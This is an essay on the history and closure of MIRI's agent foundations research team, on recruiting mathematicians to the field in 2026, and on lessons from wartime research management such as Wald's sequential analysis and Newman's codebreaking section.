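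Soares wrote that MIRI had only known how to speed up agent foundations by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician whose research taste was extremely close to its own. The software programme could also use good engineers. MIRI set out to hire ten new research staff by the end of 2019, and in its 2019 fundraiser it expected to add around ten more by the end of 2021.

Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He worried that some insights might help others build more capable AI. Some discoveries, he argued, are like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes computation safer without making it faster, while others are like probability theory, which became fundamental to machine learning. He thought it was hard to know in advance which kind a discovery was. Researchers who worried about this were holding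 back from exploring ideas, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where they had agreed to share nothing. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less feedback from outsiders and more trouble attracting recruits and donors, but he expected research to go faster overall.

The policy covered most of the agent foundations work, although the team kept publishing some of it. Soares had solved the original version of a 2014 agenda problem about when an agent can trust a successor. In 2018 he said that the paper on it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and six months later MIRI still listed it as forthcoming.

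Two years after the announcement, Soares and Yudkowsky dropped the software programme as their main effort. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that he did not know whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some of the programme's staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of it. The same document presents Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. MIRI therefore never judged agent foundations to have "largely failed".

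### How the team left

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. In MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He explained that MIRI now had more hope of persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI than of solving the technical problem in time. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength and that its experience in agent foundations could help regulators.

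MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) describes how this affected him as a member of the team. He spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the decision to leave and then on applying for grants and jobs. In August he had been out of work for over a month and had no grant, so he asked readers to support him through monthly donations. He planned to continue working on agent foundations, mainly on "tiling", the problem of determining when an agent that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. Tiling is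 also the subject of the paper that Soares had promised in 2018.

The team did not move together straight to a new organisation. Someone helping the members find one commented under the newsletter that they had not yet settled on a leader or an agenda, and expected the short-term solution to be an umbrella organisation for individual researchers. CORAL, where Kosoy and Appel are still developing their theory in 2026, is the closest to a group that continued intact, but they had never been regular members of MIRI's team. Fallenstein stayed at MIRI, whose tax filing for 2024 lists her as a research fellow. At the end of 2025, MIRI's fundraiser described a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

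### The case for the team

In the discussion of that fundraiser, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. Sabien also said that a large, speculative research push, dated to 2020 and 2021, had led to essentially nothing. Sabien was probably referring to the software programme or its last stage. This is an insider's view and comes without figures, but Sabien could have praised either project and clearly preferred the agent foundations team's results.

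Outsiders could also see a reason to fund work they found hard to judge. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity* argued that few people outside MIRI would ever produce this research, even among those who worried about AI. That is a reason to fund the research only if it is worth having, and Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had "strong reservations" about that.

A newsletter reader also raised a sharper objection to the closure. MIRI was now campaigning for a halt to AI development, and the reader asked what the extra time would be for if nobody was working on the problems in the meantime. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, although he was glad that it existed. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent, then leave the technical problem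 to them. Someone who does not share that view has good grounds to think that MIRI dropped the team too early, because slow theoretical work becomes more valuable if the campaign succeeds, and MIRI expects disaster with or without the team if it fails.

### Why MIRI closed it

MIRI's stated reason was lack of time. AI was advancing quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that this kind of work would yield significant results soon enough. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. Nine years would be long enough for about three consecutive searches like the one that led to logical induction. Soares had argued in 2018 that people cannot resolve some confusions until they have resolved earlier ones, which would limit how much time a larger team could save.

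This reason fits what MIRI had been saying since 2020, and there is no sign that MIRI was hiding another one. But it is weak evidence about the quality of the team, because a group can do excellent work and still seem too slow to someone who expects the deadline to arrive first.

Money was a smaller factor. At the end of 2023 MIRI had net assets of $19.7 million, nearly three years' spending, so it could have kept a few theorists. But it had spent $5 million more than it took in that year. It was also about to hire for its new priorities, and the team's salaries had to come out of the same shrinking reserve.

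### Why progress was slow

By the end of 2024, MIRI had concluded that technical research on alignment, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". People have offered several explanations that could apply to the agent foundations team, and the evidence against some of them is stronger than the evidence for any of them.

MIRI's progress scores support the explanation that the problems were too hard, but only for part of the agenda. Under MIRI's older headings, the area that includes the Löbian obstacle scored 3, 4 and 4 from 2015 to 2017. Over the same years, value specification (how to tell an AI what people want) scored 1, 2 and 1, and error tolerance (how to build agents that accept correction) scored 1, 1 and 2. MIRI had expected a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, so low ambitions alone don't explain the low scores. The team made more progress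 on questions that somebody had already stated mathematically than on those still closest to philosophy.

**Nobody was turning the questions into tractable mathematics.** This explanation fits the same scores equally well. MIRI had made turning philosophy into mathematics its goal in 2013, but this does not seem to have been anyone's main job. Soares moved into management within a year of writing the agenda with Fallenstein, and both later put effort into the software programme. Garrabrant was left to lead the team while also being one of its main theorists. He had shown with the Benford test that he could formalise a vague question, and he wrote exercises to teach newcomers the field's basic tools. But MIRI never tried having someone spend most of the week formalising other people's problems, so nobody can tell whether the remaining questions were too hard to formalise or lacked someone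 to do it.

**Team size.** The team was always small, and in 2016 MIRI named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks. But the highest scores date from 2015 and 2016, when the whole research staff was three to six people, and scores did not rise after the hires of 2017. From then on MIRI had money to hire, but too few mathematicians met its unusual requirements. A larger team might still have done better, though MIRI didn't test this because it expanded the other programme instead.

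**The team was isolated from academia and from experiments.** In 2013 MIRI hoped that mathematics would win academic attention, but by 2018 Soares was defending isolation, arguing that solitary people had often done the early work in a science. The team still had some outside contact. MIRI presented logical induction to economic theorists, and Garrabrant worked with an intern and three outside collaborators to write *Risks from Learned Optimization*, about AI systems that develop their own goals during training. MIRI tried to add experiments through its software programme, which did not succeed. This failure is evidence against the idea that any contact with running code would have been enough, but we can infer little from it about experiments on neural networks, which the programme was meant to replace, or about experiments that outsiders could have criticised.

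Demski believes **secrecy slowed the work** because private research gets less feedback, though he notes that some people at MIRI disagreed. He also never knew what was supposed to happen if the team found something important. Soares had reported the opposite effect from the closed retreats. Both accounts come from participants, and nobody measured the difference. MIRI announced the secrecy policy in 2018, so it can't explain the low scores for error tolerance and value specification in the three years before, or the fall in the score for world-models in 2017. The policy may have done more harm later, but there are no scores for that period.

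A simple shortage of money or staff looks like the weakest of these explanations, and secrecy can be at most part of the answer. The difficulty of the problems and the lack of a full-time formaliser are the hardest to tell apart. Distinguishing them matters most to a new group, because a director can fix only the second by hiring.

A reader commenting on the newsletter asked for a postmortem on the agent foundations work. A new group could make its own postmortem much easier to write by recording each year how many months of work each problem received, what its members tried, and why they stopped. The record could stay private where necessary. MIRI's yearly scores took up half a page, and they are still the most useful evidence available about which parts of its agenda were making progress.

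## Recruiting mathematicians to agent foundations

MIRI struggled to find suitable mathematicians, but a group that starts recruiting at the end of 2026 will have far more candidates. AI systems now prove theorems that could have made a mathematician's career, and many young mathematicians are reconsidering theirs. The group will have to work out which candidates can make progress on questions that nobody has stated properly yet, and it will have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

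### Where the candidates are

*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions in September and early October. Among those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, so the share may be higher now.

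The survey spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. The question also asked only about the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. And people who want to leave mathematics don't necessarily want to work on AI safety. Brandenberger and colleagues published 29 comments about careers and the job market, a random selection of roughly half of those they received. Only one mentions moving into AI safety, and that respondent would do so only if they became worried enough about the risk and believed they could make a difference.

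Senior mathematicians are also moving into AI safety. In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal and announced that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important question of our time and thinks a machine-learning lab is the best place for him to work on it. He also expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he has stopped taking graduate students because he might be preparing them for careers that won't exist.

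Tsimerman hopes for proofs that systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways, which is close to what agent foundations researchers want, but he still chose to join a company. Others seem to be making the same choice with less thought about safety. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum post by an academic mathematician, reports that people who have led research groups for decades are joining OpenAI without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. The post's evidence is almost entirely conversations with other mathematicians, so it can't show how common this is.

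### What moves them

A small theory group cannot match an AI company's pay or computers, but it can offer interesting problems and a reason to work on them. In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who works on agent foundations, argued that ideas, not money, persuade academics. In his view, academics have to believe that a problem is tractable and interesting, and above all that the particular methods they have spent years learning will work on it.

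Agent foundations can appeal to mathematicians. In *AI Safety for Mathematicians*, the pseudonymous mathematician alkjash tells colleagues that parts of alignment research are as beautiful as anything in pure mathematics, and gives agent foundations as the main example. The essay also argues that AI can now do the routine calculations, which leaves people to choose the right questions and formalisations, and that mathematicians have the best taste for this. That may be true, but most mathematicians have exercised their taste on subjects whose basic definitions were settled long ago.

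In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, alkjash reports persuading about 20 friends, colleagues and students, through conversation, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 5%. alkjash expects this to work less well with acquaintances, because the conversations are uncomfortable and depend on existing trust. That suggests that a new group's best recruiters are members who still have friends in mathematics departments. As a first step, alkjash suggests a reading group, which costs almost nothing and which anxious graduate students are likely to join.

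### Programmes that bring people in

MIRI relied on lists of open problems and research workshops, where visiting mathematicians worked with its staff for several days. It hired some of them. Several organisations now offer longer introductions to the field.

Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, runs a taught course called the Intensive. Participants study for about six and a half hours a day, and the April 2026 course had 20 modules, one for each day. Agent foundations is only one of several topics, including learning theory and interpretability. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) offered $5,000 towards travel and housing for the course, and $6,000 a month for a three-month research fellowship. Participants who do very well can move on to the fellowship. Iliad (2026) then added three more fellowship cohorts, citing the number and quality of its applicants.

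Dovetail's ten-week fellowship is much closer to the work of an agent foundations group. It pays £30 an hour, and fellows meet the leaders or the group two to five times a week. Dovetail has found that people need about six weeks to understand how the field's concepts relate to its research problems. That leaves about four weeks for research, so the fellowship shows how someone learns but is weak evidence of what they will eventually discover.

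MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment research, had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. Its subjects range from experiments on AI models to policy, so few fellows will be candidates for a theory group.

| Channel | Time | How people get in | Scale in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine's problem repository | As long as they like | Anyone can submit a solution | Eight research agendas |
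| Iliad Intensive | 3 to 4 weeks | Estimated mathematical strength | Four courses from August to November |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | Estimated mathematical strength | Four cohorts starting from September to December |
| Dovetail fellowship | 10 weeks | Two interviews and a paid proposal | Four to six people |
| MATS | One summer, with an optional extension of six months or more | Work tests and interviews | 120 fellows |

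A programme's scale is a poor measure of its value to a theory group. The number of participants still doing good agent foundations work two years later would be more useful. Until someone collects those figures, a new group could reasonably ask Iliad and Dovetail which former fellows were best at questioning definitions, and approach those people directly.

### What an entry problem looks like

Levine arranges *Math for AI Safety* by mathematical field, so that a logician or a probabilist can go straight to problems stated in familiar terms. The first problem, MAIS-01, concerns FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

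Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes P true. The formal system the programs use can verify this, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem says that whenever a system proves a sentence of that form, it also proves P itself. So a proof of P exists, and both programs cooperate.

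In the bounded version, each FairBot checks only proofs of up to k symbols, so the argument works only if it fits within that limit. Its length depends slightly on k because the proof has to include that number. For illustration, if the shortest proof takes 2,000 + 100 log₂ k symbols, then with a limit of 1,000 it would need about 3,000 symbols, so neither program could find it and both would defect. With a limit of 4,000, it would need about 3,200, so both would cooperate. The smallest limit that would work is about 3,160.

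Nobody knows the true formula. Levine asks about proof length in Löb's theorem itself. If a proof of "if P is provable, then P" is m symbols long, how long can the shortest proof of P be? He suggests starting by writing a bounded proof search for two simple programs and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

A logician could start on the problem immediately, without reading anything about AI risk, and would know when it was solved. But they could solve it well without asking whether proof search is a good model of how AI agents will deal with one another. AI systems can also do some of this work. One drafted about 200 pages of candidate problems for Levine in one night. Another, while checking the draft that became MAIS-01, found a gap in the published proof that bounded FairBots cooperate, and the proof's author has since corrected the theorem's hypothesis. A correct solution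 is therefore weaker evidence of an applicant's ability than it would have been two years ago.

At least one of Levine's problems, MAIS-07, also requires the solver to find a definition. It concerns neural networks that learn in stages, with long plateaus between sudden improvements. Mathematicians have a measure of how simple a finished solution is, but it makes no sense on a plateau, where the network can still improve by moving in some directions. The solver has to invent a version that works there, calculate it for a simple network, and find out whether it rises at each stage as the error falls. Levine suggests one definition but leaves the choice open. A problem like this is a much better test of whether someone enjoys looking for definitions.

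### Do packaged problems work?

Tsimerman's start in research shows why a well-chosen problem can help. As a new graduate student at Princeton, he read theory for eight months and grew increasingly anxious about whether he could succeed. He begged his adviser, Peter Sarnak, for something concrete, and Sarnak gave him a problem in the subject he had liked least as an undergraduate. Solving it convinced him that he could do research. Sarnak then gave him a series of problems he couldn't solve, so that he would learn what makes hard problems hard. According to Quanta Magazine, Tsimerman set out to choose his own research agenda only after graduate school.

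Someone who only reads about agent foundations could easily get stuck in the same way. But Sarnak chose problems for a student he knew and was there to discuss the failures, whereas a public list of problems isn't tailored to the reader and doesn't come with someone to talk to.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote *Logical Induction* with four others, doubts that problem lists can reach the important questions. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he says that alignment is more philosophical and conceptual than mathematical, and that it "just doesn't seem to work to point people at the problem." He thinks few people are willing to live with a big unresolved question for years while keeping even their basic ideas provisional. He acknowledges that he may be deluded.

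Another commenter attributes the difficulty to the problems themselves, many of which seem either ill-defined or too hard. One example is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. No such situation exists to study, so researchers have to decide by philosophical argument which properties the reasoning should have. The commenter does not rule out progress, but says that people must find formal versions of the problems that are tractable and still relevant to AI. Formalizing a problem to make it tractable can also make it irrelevant.

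A third participant asked whether neat mathematical problems had ever drawn in someone who would otherwise have lost interest, or had led to useful work. None of the replies named such a person. The FairBot theorem is a possible example of useful work, since it answered a well-defined question and people are still building on it. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the paper's six authors, joined MIRI's staff the year after it appeared, though he might have joined anyway. Scott Garrabrant's history supports Benson-Tilsen's view, because he was already pursuing the large question about logical uncertainty when he devised the Benford test himself.

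Benson-Tilsen is probably right that a list cannot convey the conceptual part of the work. That doesn't mean nobody can teach it, and Dovetail's six weeks of frequent meetings are a more serious attempt to do so than any list. A new group should use packaged problems to meet people and give them an enjoyable first month, but it should not hire someone just for solving one.

### Established researchers

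Most fellowships recruit people at the start of their careers. In 2023, the researchers Gietelink Oldenziel, Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott discussed how to reach more senior people. MacDermott proposed reversing the MATS model. A junior person who knows the alignment literature would assist an established researcher in a neighbouring subject, such as information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that subject and alignment.

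His reason was that a busy expert could build a research programme on a mistake that any well-read junior researcher would catch, such as assuming that an AI system will want whatever its training rewarded. MacDermott thought someone would have to approach such people individually, starting with those who already had some interest.

Ammann liked the direction but doubted that juniors should be central to it. She thought workshops, retreats and a circle of peers mattered more, and warned that some people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency and lose sight of AI risk. The proposal is still worth trying on a small scale, for example by paying one junior member of a group to spend three months with one professor. The group would learn something even if the professor then went back to information theory.

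Public money can also attract senior people. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, describes research areas in terms that specialists such as complexity theorists will recognise. Professors can take such a grant without leaving their universities, which makes it easier to accept but makes it harder for a small group to see them often.

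### A trial in proposing and attacking definitions

Having too many applicants can also become a problem. A mathematician leaving a postdoc for AI safety reported in the same 2026 discussion that Resolution's learning theory team had stopped taking applications because it could not keep up with them. Groups therefore need a first screen that takes them little time, followed by more demanding selection.

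Publications have become less useful for screening applicants. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) note in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour, and propose that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire. Dovetail already does something similar. After a 20-minute conversation and an hour-long interview, it pays applicants £200 to spend six to ten hours on a project proposal. An agent foundations group could adapt this process to test for the skill it most needs.

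1. Talk to each plausible applicant for 20 minutes. Ask them to explain a definition they know well and what would go wrong if it were slightly different.
2. Pay the best of them for a day's work on a vague question, such as "When does a system have a goal?" Each proposes two rival definitions, then gives the most damaging counterexample they can find to each. They may use AI, but must say how.
3. Meet for two hours without AI. Two members of the group attack the definitions, the candidate repairs or abandons them, and then the candidate attacks a definition that the group itself uses. The members write down their scores before they compare them.
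4. Offer the one or two strongest a paid trial of about three months on a real problem, with a named collaborator.

If 60 people reach the first step and 12 the second, the conversations take 20 hours and the payments come to £2,400. If each of the two members spends an hour reading each proposal, the third step takes 72 hours. The total is 92 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's time, which a group of five can spare once a year. The trial in the last step has to be fairly long because newcomers need about six weeks just to get oriented.

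Suppose a candidate suggests that a system has the goal of keeping a quantity at a certain value if the quantity stays near that value. A rock at the bottom of a valley then has the goal of staying there. The candidate adds that the system must restore the value after a disturbance, but a marble in a bowl does that too. So perhaps the system must still succeed when somebody changes the mechanisms around it. This excludes the marble, which won't climb back if someone turns the bowl upside down. It also excludes an ordinary thermostat. Levine points out that a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep chilling a room that is already too cold.

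A weak candidate will add a clause to let the thermostat back in, while a strong one will ask what the definition is for. If it is meant to pick out systems that could pursue an aim in unfamiliar circumstances, excluding the thermostat may be right. The idea also leads to a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which Levine describes. Under certain technical conditions, if an agent chooses nearly as well as possible under every local change to its environment, one can work out an approximately correct causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. A candidate does not need to know this theorem, but someone who starts to suspect that such a result exists is well worth a trial.

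Nobody has tested whether this procedure predicts good research. The group should keep the scores, including those of the people it rejects, and compare them with what the candidates have done three years later.

### Signs of a bad fit

Many excellent mathematicians would be unhappy in agent foundations, and it is kinder to find this out during a trial. Some warning signs appear within weeks.

- They answer every counterexample with another exception, and never consider that the definition might be wrong.
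- They replace the question with one that their favourite method can solve, and don't notice that they have done so.
- They can't say what anyone would learn about an AI system if their theorem were true.
- They have no interest in how current AI systems work. Gietelink Oldenziel regards this as a common failing, even among academics in AI departments.
- They ask for a new problem as soon as the present one turns out to be badly posed.

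A candidate with a strong need to finish first deserves a frank conversation. Tsimerman says that when he is close to a problem, "you just want to win", and this has served him very well. But there may be nothing to win in agent foundations for years, as Alex Altair has found. Someone who needs regular victories might do better in a group with many stated problems.

A candidate who knows little about AI safety, has few papers, or works slowly may still be a good choice. Dovetail accepts enthusiastic undergraduates who can already work at graduate level, on the grounds that nobody is an expert in the field.

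### Keeping them

Short fellowships leave people looking for their next post almost as soon as they become useful. Abram Demski, already an established researcher, lost much of half a year to such a search when MIRI's team broke up. Programmes have begun to plan for the gap between posts. PIBBSS (2025), an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, announced a six-week residency with Iliad, with the stated aim that participants go on to win funding for new groups or other projects.

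A group can do more to attract mathematicians by offering a two-year contract after the trial, even if it can then hire only one person instead of giving several people fellowships. Respondents to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues complained repeatedly of uncertainty, so two secure years would be attractive even at a modest salary. The contract should let people publish, give talks and keep a university affiliation, because someone who has left a postdoc may want to return to academia.

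AI companies will keep making offers to the people who do well. Someone who believes, as Tsimerman does, that safety work is best done inside a company will eventually leave, and a higher salary from the group is unlikely to change that. The leader should ask candidates whether they believe this before offering a contract, and should avoid putting anyone who does in sole charge of a problem.

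## How a research manager turns vague questions into mathematics

MIRI never employed anyone mainly to turn other people's vague questions into mathematics. Statisticians in wartime New York left a good record of how this can be done. In 1943 W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman heard about a naval officer's complaint that weapons tests were wasteful. They turned it into a statistical question and took it to Abraham Wald. Two days after their first meeting, Wald had the beginnings of sequential analysis, the theory of tests in which the results so far determine when to stop.

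### A captain's complaint

Wallis was director of research at the Statistical Research Group, a government-funded group at Columbia University that worked on military problems. He had a degree in psychology and some graduate training in economics, and according to *The Statistical Research Group of World War II* he never finished his doctorate. His colleagues included several of the best statisticians in the country, and about 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates, did the computing. The group carried out hundreds of analyses, on subjects ranging from rocket fuel to artillery fuzes.

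One problem was how to compare two designs of a naval projectile. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's description of the standard method. The Navy would fire the two designs in pairs, perhaps 1,000 times, and record which did better each time. A design that won more than 53% of the rounds was judged superior, and a result between 47% and 53% was inconclusive. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that there was no point in continuing.

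Wallis thought the captain might have a point, even though someone who checks the score after every round, and stops as soon as one side's lead looks convincing, will be wrong far more often than the standard method allows. He explained his reasoning in a 1950 letter, which he published thirty years later and which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) quotes at length. A test designed to stop early might be slightly worse than the standard one when it ran to full length, but it might more than make up for this by usually ending sooner. So perhaps some stopping rule carried the same risk of error but needed fewer rounds on average, and a mathematician could find out whether one did without knowing anything about projectiles.

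Wallis and Friedman made some progress on their own. Walking home one day, they discussed whether to hand the problem to someone who knew more mathematical statistics. Friedman said neither of them was likely to have such a big idea again, and he was fairly confident they could work it out. Wallis was afraid the problem was beyond his mathematics. They knew they might get little credit if they gave the idea away, but they decided to do so anyway. They had to get permission to approach Wald, whose time was "too valuable to be wasted."

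Wald was unenthusiastic when they met. The next day he phoned to say that the idea was logical, but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that the tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

### Wald's answer

Wald's test compares two hypotheses. Let f₀(x) be the probability of a result x under the first hypothesis and f₁(x) its probability under the second. After n independent results, the tester calculates

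Lₙ = [f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] × [f₁(x₂)/f₀(x₂)] × … × [f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)]

which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the results so far. The tester has chosen a lower limit below 1 and an upper limit above 1. If Lₙ falls to the lower limit, testing stops and the first hypothesis wins. If Lₙ reaches the upper limit, the second wins. Otherwise the tester fires another round.

Suppose a new design wins either 40% or 60% of rounds against the old one, and the limits are 1/19 and 19. Each win multiplies L by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each loss divides it by 1.5, so only the lead matters. A lead of seven gives L ≈ 17 and a lead of eight gives L ≈ 26. Any officer could therefore run the test by stopping when one design is eight wins ahead.

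The error rate follows from a short argument, which Lai (2009) gives in general form in *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*. Any series of rounds that ends with the new design eight ahead is about 26 times as probable if that design is better as if it is worse. The same ratio holds for the sum over all such series, so the chance of wrongly choosing the new design is about 1/26 of the chance of rightly choosing it, and therefore less than 4%. The test takes 37 rounds on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rate takes about 75. Even if the two designs are equally good, the average is still only 64, although a single test can run much longer.

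Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, which is the sort of result Wallis had asked for.

### Who did what

Schuyler noticed the waste but had no rule for avoiding it. Wallis turned Schuyler's complaint into a claim that could be true or false, and Friedman helped him explore it and saw how much it might matter. Wald found the test, the error bounds and the theory. MacTutor, a reference site on the history of mathematics, credits Wald with both the first mathematical formulation of the problem and its general solution. That seems fair, because Wallis and Friedman brought him a conjecture and some reasons to believe it, but he supplied most of the definitions.

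Other people were close to the same idea. MacTutor mentions Walter Bartky in Chicago, who had worked on it earlier, and George Barnard in England. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics adds Alan Turing, who used a form of sequential analysis in codebreaking before Wald developed his, though the details stayed secret for decades. Somebody would probably have built the theory without Wallis and Friedman, but they got it built during the war by bringing a good question to the right person. We know the story mainly from their own accounts, written years after they knew how it had turned out.

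### Max Newman's section at Bletchley Park

Turing worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where his former lecturer Max Newman ran his own section. Newman already had a record of passing on good questions. The University of Manchester's *Professor M.H.A. (Max) Newman* credits Newman's Cambridge lectures with prompting Turing's paper on computable numbers.

In December 1942 Newman took on the job of developing machine methods against Tunny, the British name for a German teleprinter cipher. After the war, members of Newman's section wrote its history, *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), which stayed secret for decades. According to this history, the section began in a single room with one cryptographer, two engineers and 16 Wrens, members of the women's naval service. After three months it was finding the machine settings for two or three messages a week.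 By May 1945 it had 26 cryptographers, 28 engineers, 273 Wrens and ten Colossus computers, and was handling hundreds of messages a week.

Newman's first 13 cryptographers came from other codebreaking sections, and all but one had codebreaking experience. Of the next 16, only three had any, and six were under 20. Newman was evidently willing to teach codebreaking to people who knew mathematics, since 26 of the 29 were professional mathematicians, research students or other university mathematicians. He also had exceptional people to choose from. *The legacy of Bletchley Park on UK mathematics* (Shiu, 2024) names several people who worked at Bletchley and were, or would become, leading mathematicians in the country.

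The cryptographers changed jobs and colleagues every week, and took turns at research. This rotation kept everyone up to date with the methods and alert to possible improvements, but it caused some administrative muddle, so the section eventually extended the two most senior jobs to three weeks. The cryptographers had most of their important ideas during routine work, wrote them up in shared research logs, and later got a week or more to develop them. With 22 cryptographers in April 1945, and usually two on research at a time, each would have had about one week of research in eleven. They discussed new methods at a weekly "Tea Party", which Michie and Good call "a democratic assembly of cryptographic staff."

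The Wrens had no such freedom and worked fixed watches in fixed jobs. Most of them could not read the research logs, because none had studied mathematics at university, but several still turned out to be good at cryptographic work. In January 1945 the section set up an elected education committee, and 14 of its 18 members were Wrens. The committee's seminars for Colossus operators were very successful.

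If someone in Newman's group proposed a better method on Monday, the number of messages solved might show by the end of the week whether it worked. Agent foundations groups have no such test, so their members can hold a tea party every week and still agree on a bad definition for years.

### The same work on an agent foundations question

Someone doing Wallis's job in agent foundations might, like Wallis, start from a complaint. For the question of when an agent should trust its successor, the complaint might come from a colleague who tests AI agents and has to repeat every safety test from the beginning whenever an agent rewrites its own instructions. The manager should ask whether that is necessary, or whether there are conditions under which one version's guarantees carry over to the next.

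The manager next formalises the question by deciding what the objects are and what would count as an answer. One could start with an agent that reasons in a formal system T and acts only when T proves that the action is safe. Such an agent faces the Löbian obstacle, which is that it cannot prove in general that a successor using T would be right about what is safe.

The agent can get around the problem by giving its successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, and so on up to T₅. An agent that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve anybody. So a good answer would be a rule for approving successors that does not get weaker at every step.

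It also helps to have an example of trusting too much. MIRI's researchers found one, which they called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some time, no matter when. If the agent is sure that its successor will press the button, it can leave the button alone. The successor can do the same, and so nobody ever presses it. The manager now has two test cases that any proposed rule must pass, and can write them down before anyone proposes one. Garrabrant's Benford test was a similar test case in the search for logical induction.

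The question in this form would suit a specialist in proof theory. If the manager asks instead when a successor is probably safe, someone who knows logical induction would be a better choice. Either version is worth writing up on a single page that an expert can understand in an hour. The manager can then ask the expert for a day or two of thought, about as long as Wald needed.

Whoever solves a problem will get most of the credit, so a group should agree beforehand that formulating a question well counts as a success for the manager. Otherwise the manager has a reason to keep the best questions instead of sharing them.

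Newman's section suggests giving people free time soon after they have an idea, instead of spreading it evenly through the year. If a member of a group of five finds a promising rule for trusting successors, the manager could take over that person's share of interviews, reviewing and grant reports for the next fortnight. Relief from grant applications matters most, because they can take months, as they did for Demski.

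Managers also have to decide when to stop unproductive work, and experts' hunches are a poor guide. The day before Wald found his test, his hunch was that nothing would come of the idea. Warren Weaver, who oversaw the Statistical Research Group's work for the government, had a related problem with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. According to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*, Wiener began to develop cybernetics, his theory of control and communication, on a wartime contract under Weaver. The contract was not renewed because the work was not practical enough. That may well have been the right decision in a war, but a foundational group that used the same standard would drop some of its best work.

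A fairer method is to agree at the start on what would count as a dead end. If after three months the researcher has found only rules that fail one of the two test cases, they might spend another month trying to prove that no rule of that kind can pass both. A proof would itself be a result. If they can't find a proof, they write down what failed and why, and turn to something else.

Criticism should come partly from people outside the problem. Logicians might spend a year improving a rule for agents that act only on proofs, when the colleague who made the original complaint could have told them in five minutes that none of the agents she tests work like that. She might be wrong to conclude that the rule is useless, but the researchers should have to answer her before they start.

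### What studies of leadership show

Two successful cases cannot show that managers make groups more productive. The broader evidence is mostly correlational, and little of it concerns theorists.

Carole Bland and Mack Ruffin's 1992 review of research productivity studies lists leadership among the features of productive groups, partly because leaders influence many of the other features. The best leaders had a research background, even if they no longer did much research. Bland and Ruffin also found that researchers should set their own goals, together with their leader and colleagues, and that too much autonomy can harm junior researchers. Both wartime cases fit these findings. Wallis was a weaker mathematician than Wald, but he knew enough statistics to see that Schuyler's complaint might lead to a theorem.

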